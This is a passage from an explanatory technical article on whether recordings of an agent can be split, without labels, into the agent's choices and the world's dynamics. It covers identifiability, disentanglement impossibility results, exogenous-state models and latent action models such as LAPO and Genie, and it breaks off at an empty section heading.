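# Whether agent intent can be disentangled from world dynamics without supervision

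## Rollouts, policies and what separating agent from world means

Disentangling agent intent from world dynamics is a problem in machine learning and statistics. Given recordings of an agent, such as a person, a robot or a game-playing program, the goal is to learn a model that separates what the agent chose to do from what happened in response or would have happened anyway. The recordings show both at once. When a cart rolls a metre forward, the person behind it may have pushed it, the wind may have, or both. "Without supervision" means that nobody has labelled which parts of the recorded behaviour came from the agent and which came from the world.

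Researchers disagree about how far an agent can be separated from its world without supervision. Some argue that recordings alone can never determine the separation, others that structure present in ordinary recordings determines it, and others that a little outside information is both needed and enough. The agent's goals may also remain ambiguous even when every action is recorded.

Much of the demand for separating agent from world comes from robotics. Video of people handling objects is plentiful, but video with the matching motor commands is scarce. Lee, Cho and colleagues explain in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) that collecting action labels usually takes expert teleoperation, careful curation and repeated calibration. Latent action models are meant to avoid the need for these labels by inferring a hidden code for what happened between two frames. The separation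 is also useful in planning. As Villaflor, Huang and colleagues point out in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent has full control of its actions but only limited influence over what follows. A planner should therefore choose the best action while averaging over what the world may do, or preparing for the worst of it. If its model doesn't separate the agent's actions from the world's response, it will favour plans that work only when events happen to turn out well. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) adds that treating controllable and uncontrollable variables together also wastes exploration and data. The separation can also help people who want to understand the agent. In *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (2021), Van-Horenbeke and Peer give the example of an onlooker watching someone wash dishes,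 who understands what the person is trying to achieve, expects the rinsing to come next, and can help.

### A rollout and its probability

At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s'. The agent's actions change the world, but the world can also change on its own, as OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes. These independent changes make it difficult to separate the agent from the world.

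A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. The world dynamics, T(s'|s,a), give the probability that the world moves to s' when the agent does a in s. Control engineers call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, according to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy depends only on the present state, and the dynamics only on the present state and action, then the probability of a whole rollout is a product, which Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *IL-flOw*, write in this form:

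p(rollout) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Every π in the product describes the agent, and every T describes the world. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) stresses that the environment alone determines T, regardless of the policy. The product therefore separates agent from world in theory, but whether anyone can recover that separation from data is disputed.

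Suppose an operator is moving a cart along a straight track towards a distant shed on a gusty day. At each step she either pushes, which moves the cart one metre forward, or rests. Each gust moves it a metre forward, a metre back or not at all, and the two effects add up. Four steps might go like this:

| Step | Position | Push | Gust | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 1 m | 0 m | 1 m |
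| 1 | 1 m | 1 m | +1 m | 3 m |
| 2 | 3 m | 0 m | −1 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 2 m | 1 m | 0 m | 3 m |
| *In the recording?* | *always* | *sometimes* | *never* | *always* |

Suppose she pushes with probability 0.8 at every step, and a gust blows forward a quarter of the time, back a quarter of the time, and not at all otherwise. The policy terms multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024. The dynamics terms multiply to 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.0156. Given the starting point, the probability of this rollout is the product of the two, 0.0016.

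Separating her pushes from the gusts is much easier when the recording includes the push column. If the cart's handle has a force sensor, her pushes are recorded and the gusts can be found by subtraction. The policy can then be learned by counting how often she pushed. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why this works in general: taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the T terms drop out because they do not depend on π, leaving an ordinary classification or regression problem.

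A video from across the field holds only the positions: 0, 1, 3, 2, 3. Some of the rest follows by logic. The two-metre jump needs both a push and a tailwind, and the step back needs a rest and a headwind. But each of the two one-metre advances could be a push in still air or a gust behind a resting operator, so four different histories fit the film. Chang and colleagues give the formula for this case, in which the actions disappear into a sum (an integral, if actions are continuous):

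p(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a)

For a one-metre advance, the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. Someone with a long enough film can work out the 0.45, but not the four numbers used to calculate it.

### Models with hidden variables

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the data. Pushes and gusts are the obvious candidates for the filmed cart. The variational autoencoder (VAE), described in Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), is a common tool for learning such models with neural networks.

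It starts from a prior p(z), a simple distribution over the latent variable z, often a standard bell curve. A neural network called the decoder turns any value of z into a distribution over observations, p(x|z). Drawing a z from the prior and then an x from the decoder produces a simulated recording. To train the model one would like to raise the probability p(x) of each real recording, but p(x) adds up contributions from every possible z, and with a neural decoder nobody can compute that total. So a second network, the encoder, takes in a recording x and puts out a distribution q(z|x) over the values of z that could have produced it. Training adjusts both networks together to raise a quantity that one can estimate, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

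ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability of x when z comes from the encoder, and it is high when the decoder can rebuild x from z. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that with Gaussian noise this term amounts to a squared reconstruction error. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to keep the encoder's output close to the prior. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match.

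The same bound has a second form:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

This shows why it is a lower bound, and that the gap closes when the encoder matches p(z|x). But p(z|x) is the model's posterior, the distribution z would have if the model's prior and decoder were right. The formula includes neither the true push nor the true gust, so a VAE can reach the best attainable score with an encoder that matches its decoder perfectly, even if that decoder models the world incorrectly. A cruder failure is that training often leaves the latent variables unused when the decoder is powerful enough, as Villaflor and colleagues note.

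### Why a perfect predictor can have the wrong parts

Comparing two models of the filmed cart gives an exact example. Model A is the set-up above. In model B, the operator pushes only half the time and the wind mostly blows towards the shed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pushes | 80% | 50% |
| Gust back / none / forward | 25 / 50 / 25% | 10 / 50 / 40% |
| Cart moves −1 / 0 / +1 / +2 m | 5 / 30 / 45 / 20% | 5 / 30 / 45 / 20% |
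| Odds that a one-metre advance was a push | 8 to 1 | 5 to 4 |

An operator who works hard in changeable weather and one who makes little effort with the wind behind her produce exactly the same films. Longer films will not help, because even an endless record of positions gives only the third row. Both models predict the cart's movements as well as possible, but at least one of them is wrong about the operator.

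*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a statistical model with parameters θ as identifiable if any two settings θ₁ and θ₂ that produce the same distribution of observations must be equal. This is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, so better training cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable. The paper uses the example of a coin, whose probability of heads is identifiable because enough tosses will reveal it. If the coin is replaced by a program that draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" when the number is above zero, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

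The trade between operator and wind also doesn't depend on the numbers being round. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that, in a family of models with a flexible latent distribution, a change in that distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the parameters, so that the data look the same. This holds even if the latent distribution's mean, variance, or any finite list of such moments is fixed.

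The strict definition is too demanding in practice, so people settle for identifiability up to harmless changes. Hyvärinen and colleagues accept an arbitrary rescaling of each latent variable. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) accepts swapping the variables' labels or exchanging the meanings of 0 and 1. These changes are harmless for most statistical purposes, but swapping labels is less harmless when the goal is to separate agent from world. A model might correctly recover two independent causes of the cart's motion without identifying which one is the operator.

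Disentanglement is a related idea with a looser definition. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, say that no formal definition is widely accepted, and offer the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor in the learned representation. A disentangled representation of the cart would have one coordinate that responds only to pushes and another that responds only to gusts. Unlike identifiability, disentanglement is a property of a particular trained model, measured against the true factors, so a model can be disentangled by luck. Someone without access to the true factors would need identifiability, up to relabelling and rescaling, to justify believing that a model is disentangled. Locatello and colleagues prove that no unsupervised method can justify that belief without assumptions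 about both the model and the data.

### What "without supervision" rules out

Hyvärinen and colleagues call learning unsupervised when only the observations x are available, with no accompanying labels or outputs. Taken strictly, this definition excludes lists of actions and any record of which moving figure is the agent, which two clips show the same action, or what the operator intended. It also excludes training fifty models and keeping the one that scores best against labels, which is an easy way to introduce supervision indirectly.

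Whether recorded actions count as supervision depends on what the recording includes. If it includes readings from the sensor in the handle, the pushes belong to x, and "unsupervised" means only that nobody has labelled plans or goals. If the recording is a film, adding a list of pushes is supervision. Readers can easily mistake a result about one kind of data for a result about the other.

Between no labels and full labels lie several grades of weak supervision. For video, a rough order of cost, cheapest first, would be:

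1. the order of the frames, which every rollout has, and which many would not count as supervision at all
2. optical flow, a map of how each patch of the image moves between frames, which software computes from the footage
3. the identity of the actor, at perhaps one mark per clip
4. a description of each clip in words
5. paired observations, such as a second camera filming the same moment
6. the true actions for a small share of the footage

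Lee and colleagues identify flow, language, multiple viewpoints and a few action labels as remedies in recent work on latent action models. The middle of the ranking is arguable, because a second camera costs little in a laboratory but cannot be added to existing footage.

### Action, plan and goal

Van-Horenbeke and Peer report that several authors advise against the term "intent recognition" because different fields, and sometimes people within one field, define intention in very different ways. Here, "intent" has three senses. The action is the choice at one step, such as her push at step 3. The plan is the pattern of choices over a whole rollout, such as pushing about four times in five. The goal is what the choices are for, in this case getting the cart to the shed. One can write a goal as a reward function, which scores the states that the agent might bring about, as *Goal Recognition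 using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) notes.

These levels are relative. In Van-Horenbeke and Peer's example, "go to the bakery" is an action for someone who wants bread and a goal for someone who is leaving the house. One level also doesn't determine the next. A raised leg may be part of a ballet or a fight, and two people may reach for the same high shelf in different ways, one by standing on tiptoe and the other by climbing on a chair.

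Philosophers divide intention differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action, and cites Elizabeth Anscombe's warning against treating these as separate meanings of the word. One can accept this warning and still distinguish action, plan and goal, because a model can be right about one and wrong about another.

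How hard it is to recover the action, the plan and the goal depends on whether the data include actions. If actions are recorded, the action is known, and the plan can be estimated by counting how often the operator takes each action in each situation, at least when the recording also contains whatever she was responding to. The goal still has to be inferred. If actions are hidden, an error about the actions also causes errors about the plan and the goal. For example, an observer who has settled on model B will think the operator is lazy, and may doubt that she wants the cart in the shed.

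### A state in two parts

Most films also contain movement that has no bearing on the agent. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, picture an agent walking past a pond in a park while its camera takes in ducks, ripples, swaying trees and changing light. They model this with the exogenous block Markov decision process, or Ex-BMDP. A Markov decision process is the set-up already described, with states, actions and dynamics, plus a reward. In an Ex-BMDP the state has two parts: an endogenous part s, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part ξ (the Greek letter xi), which it cannot. The dynamics divide accordingly:

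T(s', ξ' | s, ξ, a) = T_s(s'|s,a) · T_ξ(ξ'|ξ)

The action appears only in the first factor, and neither part affects the other. The word "block" refers to the further assumption that the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state, and that no two states can produce the same observation. Both s and ξ can therefore be worked out from a single observation. The number of endogenous states is finite, while the exogenous part can be arbitrarily large and complicated.

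Work in this setting often assumes that the agent follows an endogenous policy, which *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) defines as a policy that does not depend on the exogenous noise. Lee and colleagues assume that whoever produced the videos followed such a policy. The probability of each step in a rollout is then the product of three factors, π(a|s), T_s(s'|s,a) and T_ξ(ξ'|ξ). The assumption fails if, for example, a walker stops to look at ducks, because the walker's action then depends on the exogenous noise.

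There are two separations to make: the policy from the world, and, within the world, the part that responds to the agent from the part that does not. Making the second correctly does not achieve the first. In the simulated bodies of *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for learning control from video with visual distractions, the endogenous variables include joint positions and velocities, and the exogenous ones are camera viewpoint, background and body colour. For driving, however, *DMC-VB* counts all vehicles and obstacles as endogenous and only the scenery as exogenous, so a model that found this split perfectly would still group every other driver with the agent.

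The operator's wind does not fit the Ex-BMDP well either. A gust moves the cart, so it cannot belong to ξ, which by definition does not affect s. If gusts are independent from one step to the next, they can count as randomness inside T_s. If the wind rises and dies away over several steps, s has to include its strength, even though nobody on the track controls it. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich and colleagues, 2018) uses an older, looser definition that lets the exogenous state affect the controlled part. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) uses a version in which the next state is a function of the present state, the action and an outside input that the action does not influence. The cart's rule, position plus push plus gust, has exactly that form. A theorem that assumes the exogenous state never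 affects s, as is true of the ducks, may fail for gusts.

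## The view that recordings alone cannot fix the split

A film of the cart's positions fits two different models, one in which the operator works hard and one in which the wind helps. Those who hold that recordings alone cannot fix the split think a better camera would not be enough, even if it also captured the operator's posture and the flags by the track. They rely on a theorem about latent variables, which holds even when the film leaves nothing out, and on a proposition about agents whose actions nobody recorded.

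### Rotating choice and luck

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the theorem. It concerns two or more continuous latent factors that are statistically independent, so that their joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d). Statisticians call this a factorised prior. For any such density there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

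- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- A change in any one old factor changes every new factor. (Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere, for all i and j.)

The new factors are a thorough mixture of the old ones, yet their statistics are identical.

Two bell curves give the simplest case. Suppose each day's film of the operator depends on two numbers: c for choice, meaning how hard she decides to push that day, and l for luck, meaning how kind the wind is. Each follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. Suppose also that the film is rich enough for someone who knew what to look for to read off both numbers, one from her shoulders and the other from a flag. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

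u = (c + l)/√2 and v = (l − c)/√2

The joint density of c and l is (1/2π) exp(−(c² + l²)/2), which depends only on c² + l². Since u² + v² = c² + l², the pair (u, v) has the same density, so u and v also follow independent standard bell curves. A decoder that takes u and v as inputs can recover c = (u − v)/√2 and l = (u + v)/√2 and then generate the film as before, so it produces the same films with the same probabilities.

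| Day | Choice c | Luck l | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Tailwind | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Headwind | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The operator makes the same choice on all three days, but u and v differ every time. A model built on u and v would describe each day by how well it went overall and by how much luck exceeded effort. Both quantities are sensible, and the films contain no evidence that they are the wrong ones. An encoder that recovers c and l exactly is fully disentangled if c and l are the true factors, but fully entangled if the true factors are u and v.

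Preferring the simpler network doesn't rule out either split. A neural decoder typically starts by multiplying its inputs by a matrix of weights, and the rotation only replaces that matrix with another of the same size and the same sum of squared entries.

Bell curves are unusual in that a pair of them looks the same from every angle, so one may suspect that the trick depends on them. It doesn't. For factors of any other shape, Locatello and colleagues build f in four steps:

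1. Replace the value of each factor by its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has that percentile on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

On a day when the operator's effort is at the 90th percentile and her luck is exactly average, the bell-curve values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, which convert back to the 82nd and 18th percentiles. Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also mixes the two factors, so there are infinitely many alternative splits.

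More footage doesn't help either. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with learning from labels, where even a crude method that copies the answer from the most similar known examples will converge on the truth given unlimited data. No method has that guarantee without labels or assumptions.

The theorem requires independent factors, but in a rollout the agent's choices usually respond to events. For instance, the operator may push harder after a headwind. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. Dependence is unlikely to help the modeller, because dropping the independence assumption allows more candidate models. It could help only a modeller who already knew its form.

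### An older result about mixed signals

The problem predates the variational autoencoder. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian distribution, the sources are identifiable up to their order, scale and sign. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they gave a method for constructing families of them.

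Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, trace the underlying construction to work by Darmois in the 1950s. The construction takes two measurements from the film, x₁ and x₂, and uses x₁ as the first component. The second component is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 for every value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁, and the two components together are enough to rebuild the data.

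The choice of x₁ was arbitrary, however. If we had chosen the brightness of one pixel instead, that pixel would pass for the operator's choice and the construction would express everything else as luck. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka call the conclusion that a raw measurement is always a true component "absurd". They accept the mathematics and conclude that independence alone is far too weak a requirement to identify the real causes.

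In a companion review, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 1999 result as a slight generalisation of Darmois's and the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on it. Locatello and colleagues also acknowledge the earlier work, and say their main new contribution is to explicitly construct factors that are completely entangled with one another. The variational autoencoder has an additional problem because its usual prior is a set of independent bell curves. It is therefore vulnerable to plain rotation, which statisticians had long known about from linear factor analysis, as well as to Darmois's construction.

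### Twelve thousand models and their seeds

To test whether the failure that the theorem allows happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew, such as the position and size of a drawn shape. They compared six variants of the VAE, all of which add some pressure towards disentanglement. The β-VAE, for example, multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a number β, usually above 1, which pushes the encoder harder towards the prior. Other variants directly penalise statistical dependence between the latent variables. The researchers ran each variant at six strengths of this pressure, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the starting weights.

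Disentanglement scores depended less on the method than on the regularization strength and random seed combined. Averaged across six ways of scoring disentanglement, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with bad settings and a lucky seed scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

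That matters because the good runs are easy to recognise only with labels, which the exercise is meant to do without. Locatello and colleagues tested quantities that can be computed without labels, including reconstruction error and the ELBO, and found no clear link to disentanglement. They also tried reusing the method and strength that had worked best on a labelled dataset. This strategy did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9% when the scoring method changed too, which is little better than chance.

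Most of the methods made the sampled latent variables uncorrelated, as intended, but the models were still entangled to varying degrees, so poor optimisation does not explain the failure. This result would be expected if many different sets of factors satisfy the same requirement. Still, the experiment is not a direct test of the theorem. The researchers fixed six regularisation strengths in advance, and some methods might have done better at others. The images were also separate stills, with no agent or passage of time, so the results apply to films of behaviour only by analogy.

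The 2020 journal version by Locatello and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions, but newer methods have since scored higher. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares methods on a scale called DCI, where 1 means that each latent variable helps predict only one true factor. On simple rendered scenes, it reports 0.61 for FactorVAE, one of the variants from 2019, with a spread of 0.08 between runs, and 0.72 for the more recent DisDiff-VQ, with a spread of 0.01. On the harder MPI3D images, the two methods score 0.24 and 0.34, so the newer one does better, but its representations are still far from disentangled.

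The seed has affected some models more than others. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found little variation across seeds for FactorVAE and the standard VAE, but the β-VAE's DCI score on one dataset ranged from 0.157 to 0.471. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and found markedly different encodings. It reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error in each model family, which it lists as a limitation.

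Researchers have also made some progress on choosing models without labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses a score, proposed by Duan and colleagues in 2019, that measures how well models trained from different seeds agree. Models can be entangled in many ways but disentangled in only a few, so agreement suggests that they are disentangled. The paper nevertheless calls the problem "notoriously difficult". Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs share an architecture and a training method, which may lead them to the same wrong answer.

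Even when a model separates its latent variables well, someone still has to work out what each one stands for. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, uses labels to automate this step.

### From images to hidden actions

Films of agents add further difficulties because they can lose information in two ways, as *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) explains. Different physical changes may look alike on camera, and different actions may lead to the same physical change. The cart's one-metre advances are an example of the second, so a sharper picture of the cart would not show whether a push or a gust moved it.

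Latent action models can also fail in cruder ways. In these models, an inverse model infers a hidden code from two successive frames, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) points out that, without restrictions, the inverse model can copy the whole second frame into the code. The forward model then predicts perfectly by copying it back out, but the code contains the future frame instead of representing the action. The opposite failure can occur when an agent always does the same thing in the same situation and the world is also predictable. The first frame is then enough to predict the second, so the forward model doesn't need the code, which may be the same for every action.

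A code too small to hold a whole frame prevents copying. But the code still has to represent the agent's action rather than some other cause of the change, and Schur's proposition concerns this problem.

### A television that changes channel

In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) imagines a video of a television whose channel changes from time to time. An unseen viewer may be pressing a remote control, or the set may be broken and changing channels by itself.

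Suppose there are two channels and the picture flips from one to the other at half of all steps. Each of these accounts fits:

| Account | Flips if pressed | Flips if not pressed | Viewer presses | Flips overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken set, nobody touches it | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Sound set, active viewer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Unreliable set, active viewer | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
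| Jumpy set, less active viewer | 100% | 33⅓% | 25% | 50% |

Schur's proof uses the numbers in the second and third rows. In the last row, a quarter of the steps have a press, and the picture flips on all of them. It also flips unprompted on a third of the remaining steps, so the total is 25% + 25% = 50%. Even the 0% for the broken set is a guess, because someone could press the remote all evening without changing the picture.

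All four accounts predict the picture equally well, but they differ on what would happen if somebody hid the remote. A working set would stay on one channel, the jumpy one would change channels a third of the time, and the broken one would behave as before. So the ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to use the model to act, as well as to anyone curious about the viewer.

A little matrix algebra shows how general the problem is. Write P for the observed probabilities of what comes next from a given state. Let T be a matrix with one column per action, giving the probabilities of each outcome after that action, and let Π hold the probabilities with which the agent picks each action. Then P = TΠ. For any invertible matrix S, it is also true that

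P = TΠ = (TS)(S⁻¹Π)

so TS can serve as a different world and S⁻¹Π as a different agent, and the film stays the same.

For the sound set, with "flips" listed before "stays", the columns of T are (1, 0) for pressing and (0, 1) for not pressing, and Π is (½, ½). If S has columns (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾), TS is the unreliable set and S⁻¹Π is still (½, ½), so the viewer's habits don't change. If S instead has columns (1, 0) and (⅓, ⅔), TS is the jumpy set and S⁻¹Π is (¼, ¾), so the viewer presses half as often as before.

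Not every S is allowed, because both new factors have to consist of genuine probabilities. There are three conditions:

- Each column of S sums to 1, which makes the columns of TS and S⁻¹Π sum to 1 as well.
- TS has no negative entries.
- S⁻¹Π has no negative entries.

S can contain negative numbers and still produce two valid factors. For example, the matrix that converts the unreliable set back to the sound one has columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). If S just reorders the columns, it only swaps the names of the actions.

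Let p be the chance of a flip after a press and q the chance without one, and call the action that makes flipping likelier "pressing". Starting from the sound set, we can reach exactly those sets where p is at least ½, q is at most ½, and the two are not equal. The viewer must then press with probability (½ − q)/(p − q). The conditions exclude the fully broken set, where p and q are both ½, because its two columns are identical and the S that would produce it has no inverse. They still allow sets arbitrarily close to it.

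A single viewer's film limits how the world could work. If the picture flipped at 95% of steps, pressing would have to cause a flip at least 95% of the time. Within those limits, the viewer's habits can still vary widely.

Schur's proposition, like the algebra, deals with one state at a time and uses only the frequencies of what comes next. Those frequencies are the only evidence available if the viewer's choice and the set's response depend only on the present picture. A viewer who changes channel only during advertisements, and remembers how long they have lasted, would leave evidence in the timing that the proposition doesn't use. Schur also assumes a film of one viewer, and goes on to prove that films of several identified viewers can remove the ambiguity if their habits differ enough.

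Even when the split is identifiable, it can be hard to learn. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) cites a result showing that learning from video can take exponentially more data than learning from recorded actions when background noise is correlated with the actions.

### What the theorems leave open

The 2019 theorem covers arbitrary generative models, where the decoder can be any function, so a method has to assume something to find the true factors. The theorem leaves open that some assumptions could work, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. An inductive bias is whatever leads a method to prefer one solution over another that fits equally well. They add that the bias has to suit the data as well as the model, since preferring one solution doesn't help if the world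 matches a different one.

A small restriction on how the factors are mixed can make them identifiable. Suppose choice and luck are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that together they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and at the diamond's right-hand corner, where u is largest, v can only be zero. The rotated factors are therefore not independent, which rules them out as the original factors. The theorem avoids this by bending the square as well as rotating it, but a decoder restricted to linear functions could not undo the bend. Linear mixing is unrealistic for video, but other restrictions also work. Hyvarinen and Pajunen themselves found that, for two factors and under some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles, and *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves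 identifiability for angle-preserving mixing more generally. Darmois's construction also assumes that the data points are independent of one another, but successive frames of a film are not.

In the television example, assuming that the set works is enough to separate the viewer from the set, because the viewer must then press the button exactly as often as the channel flips. But anyone who assumes this about a broken set will conclude with complete confidence that an invisible person is pressing buttons half the time. The film can't reveal the mistake, since a working set with a suitable viewer could produce any rate of flipping. The best remaining argument for the view is that any separation obtained from one agent's film depends partly on an assumption, and the film may be unable to show that the assumption is wrong.

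The argument is weaker against assumptions that the data could contradict. Most datasets do not fit a linear mixture of independent sources, so a modeller who assumes one could easily be proved wrong. A good fit does not prove the assumption, because a nonlinear alternative always fits too, but it is much better support than the data can give the assumption that the television works. It would help if researchers said which kind of assumption they were making. *Position* (2026), a paper on what should count as unsupervised learning in computer vision, asks authors to separate essential assumptions from incidental ones and to disclose how they selected their data and whether they tuned anything on the evaluation data. By that standard, a model of the television built without labels, but on the assumption that televisions work, would have to disclose that assumption.

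## The view that ordinary structure in the data is enough

The television puzzle disappears if we assume that the set works. Researchers who are more hopeful about learning from recordings make similar assumptions, but look for ones that hold in most worlds. They assume that an agent usually has only a few possible actions, that the same action has similar effects in similar situations, and that most causes, such as wind and effort, persist from one moment to the next and directly affect only a few things. These assumptions don't require labels, and several theorems show that a model built on them can recover hidden causes that would otherwise stay mixed together.

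### Squeezing the change between frames into a code

Latent action models put this view into practice. Many of them follow the design of LAPO (short for latent action policies), which Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, developed on video-game footage. Training works like this:

1. An inverse model takes in two successive frames, with one earlier frame for context, and produces a list of numbers, the latent action.
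2. A bottleneck replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook of limited size, a step known as vector quantisation.
3. A forward model takes in the earlier frames and the codebook entry, and predicts the second frame.
4. An optimiser adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖predicted frame − actual frame‖².

Because the bottleneck prevents copying, the code has room only for a short description of what changed. Schmidt and Jiang hypothesize that in a deterministic world, the agent's action is a very efficient description of that change. On a windless day, "pushed" or "rested" is enough to predict the cart's next position.

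The inverse model then assigns a code to every step of the footage, and another network, the latent policy, learns to predict the code from the present and past frames alone. This policy imitates the demonstrator but outputs codes instead of button presses. Schmidt and Jiang translated the codes into button presses with a decoder, which they trained either on a small set of steps with recorded actions or by letting the system play the game for rewards.

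LAPO learned from about 8 million frames of expert play, with the actions removed, in Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. After 4 million frames of further practice in the games, it matched the expert on average and beat it in 9 of the 16. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 44% of the expert's score after the same amount of practice from scratch. Without any further practice, LAPO matched PPO's score using a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled steps.

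These scores show that the codes are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the codes are the player's actions, since the practice supplied true actions and rewards. For more direct evidence, Schmidt and Jiang plotted the codes and coloured each by the action the player had taken. In seven games, the codes formed clear clusters matching the actions. In five others, including CoinRun, the clusters were fragmented. In those games the camera follows the player, so the code also had to describe scenery coming into view. Even in BigFish, one of the clear cases, each action had four separate clusters. Schmidt and Jiang think LAPO beat an earlier method, ILPO, partly because its code has room for chance events and off-screen information. This room improves predictions, but it also lets the code include things the player didn't do.

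*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) scaled the idea up to 11 billion parameters and 30,000 hours of footage from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games. The model has only eight latent actions, or three bits per step. A user supplies a starting picture and chooses one of the eight, and the model generates the next frame. The actions are unlabelled, but Bruce and colleagues found that each kept its meaning from one picture to another, so a user could learn them like the buttons on a new controller. A smaller model, trained on robot videos without their action records, also learned consistent latent actions, including moving the arm down, up and left.

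Their best test used CoinRun, which the model had almost certainly never been trained on. They used the model to label expert videos with codes, trained a policy to predict those codes, and translated the codes into real actions using 200 expert samples. The policy scored as well as one trained entirely on true actions. The translation did not depend on the current frame, so the policy would have failed if a code meant "left" in one place and "jump" in another. This is better evidence than LAPO's clusters that codes can have a fixed meaning. Bruce and colleagues also report a controllability score, which measures how much a generated video changes when random codes replace the inferred ones. This score is weaker evidence about whose actions the codes represent, because codes that controlled the weather would also score well.

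Both systems are now dated, but the approach is still in use. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers in 2026 use latent actions as stand-in labels for training world models and the large models that control robots from images and written instructions. Procgen is also still used for testing. *LAFP* (2026), which learns the latent policy with a technique called flow matching, reports success rates on all 16 games. Claims about what the codes mean have become more careful. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* describes its codes as building blocks of change and says that only later supervision determines which actions they stand for.

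### When the codes must match the actions

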